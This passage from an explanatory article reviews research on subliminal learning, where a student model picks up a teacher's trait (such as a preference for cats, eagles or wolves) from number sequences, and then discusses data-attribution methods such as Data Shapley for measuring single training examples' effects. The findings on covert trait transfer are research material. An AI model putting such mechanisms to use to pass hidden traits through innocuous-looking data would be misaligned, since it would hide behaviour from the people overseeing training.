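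The strength of the effect also depends on details the theorem doesn't cover. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a preference for cats transferred best at a LoRA rank of 8 and one for eagles at 64, while full fine-tuning transferred neither. The student also had to see a similar prompt in training and testing. At a rank of 32, with Qwen's default system prompt in both, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9% before training. Removing the system prompt for the test reduced this to 13%. One would expect this drop if the kernel between number sequences and questions about animals is large mainly when they share a prompt, but Nief and colleagues did not compute it.

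Shared initial weights aren't necessary either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different initial weights, pretraining data, sizes and architectures. In part of that work, the student trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, which carry much more information than sampled numbers. Blank and colleagues had explained why transfer fails between different models, so whether it occurs probably depends on how the teacher's signal reaches the student. The theorem gives one sufficient condition for the student's first step to go in the teacher's direction, but other mechanisms must be able to produce transfer when that condition isn't met.

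### How large is one example's effect?

For the size of an effect, the best evidence comes from data attribution, which gives each training example a share of the credit for a model's performance. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* calculates these shares one step at a time. To first order, an example $z$ in the current batch changes the loss on a validation text by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla L_z$$

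and its total score is the sum of these terms over every step that used it. In terms of the three factors, each term is the kernel between the two texts with a residual on either side.

First-order scores ignore the other examples in the batch. The second-order version adds a term for each pair of examples and splits it equally between them, following the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. For example, a batch might contain two copies of a text, each with a first-order effect of −0.10 on the loss. Because of curvature, one copy alone would change the loss by −0.09, and both together by −0.16. The second-order method gives each copy −0.08, for a total of −0.16, while the first-order scores add up to −0.20.

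In the paper's GPT-2 test, the first-order errors were at most about 10%, but they apply to random subsets of a batch, not single examples. The test also used plain gradient descent steps, although the model was trained with AdamW. The paper treats plain gradient descent as a stand-in because its method doesn't extend easily to Adam's rescaling.

The newer test by Ding and colleagues fills both gaps by scoring individual examples under Adam. Its scores correlated almost perfectly with the actual changes, which is the strongest published result for the effects of single examples. A correlation alone can't confirm the size of an effect, but together with the small errors on GPT-2, it suggests that the kernel can predict the size of an example's immediate effect well, given the right optimizer and an effect that isn't close to zero.

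Over a whole training run, the evidence is again mostly about the direction of an example's effect. The GPT-2 scores were negative for about 16% of the training data, even though its creators had already filtered it several times. Removing that data made training noticeably faster, which supports the signs of the scores. But much of the removed text was visibly noisy, so a simpler filter might have produced some of the same speedup. The scores also changed during training. General text contributed most early on, whatever the validation text was about, and text on the same topic as the validation text mattered more later. A kernel computed only at the start would not have captured this shift.

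Even perfect scores for every step wouldn't show how the final model would differ if an example had never been in the training data, which is often what people want to know. The scores measure what the example did on the path that training actually took. Removing it would change the weights, and therefore the gradients at every later step. Experiments by Liu, Xie and colleagues showed that even a tiny change to the weights can alter many predictions within a few hundred steps. The summed scores leave out these later effects.
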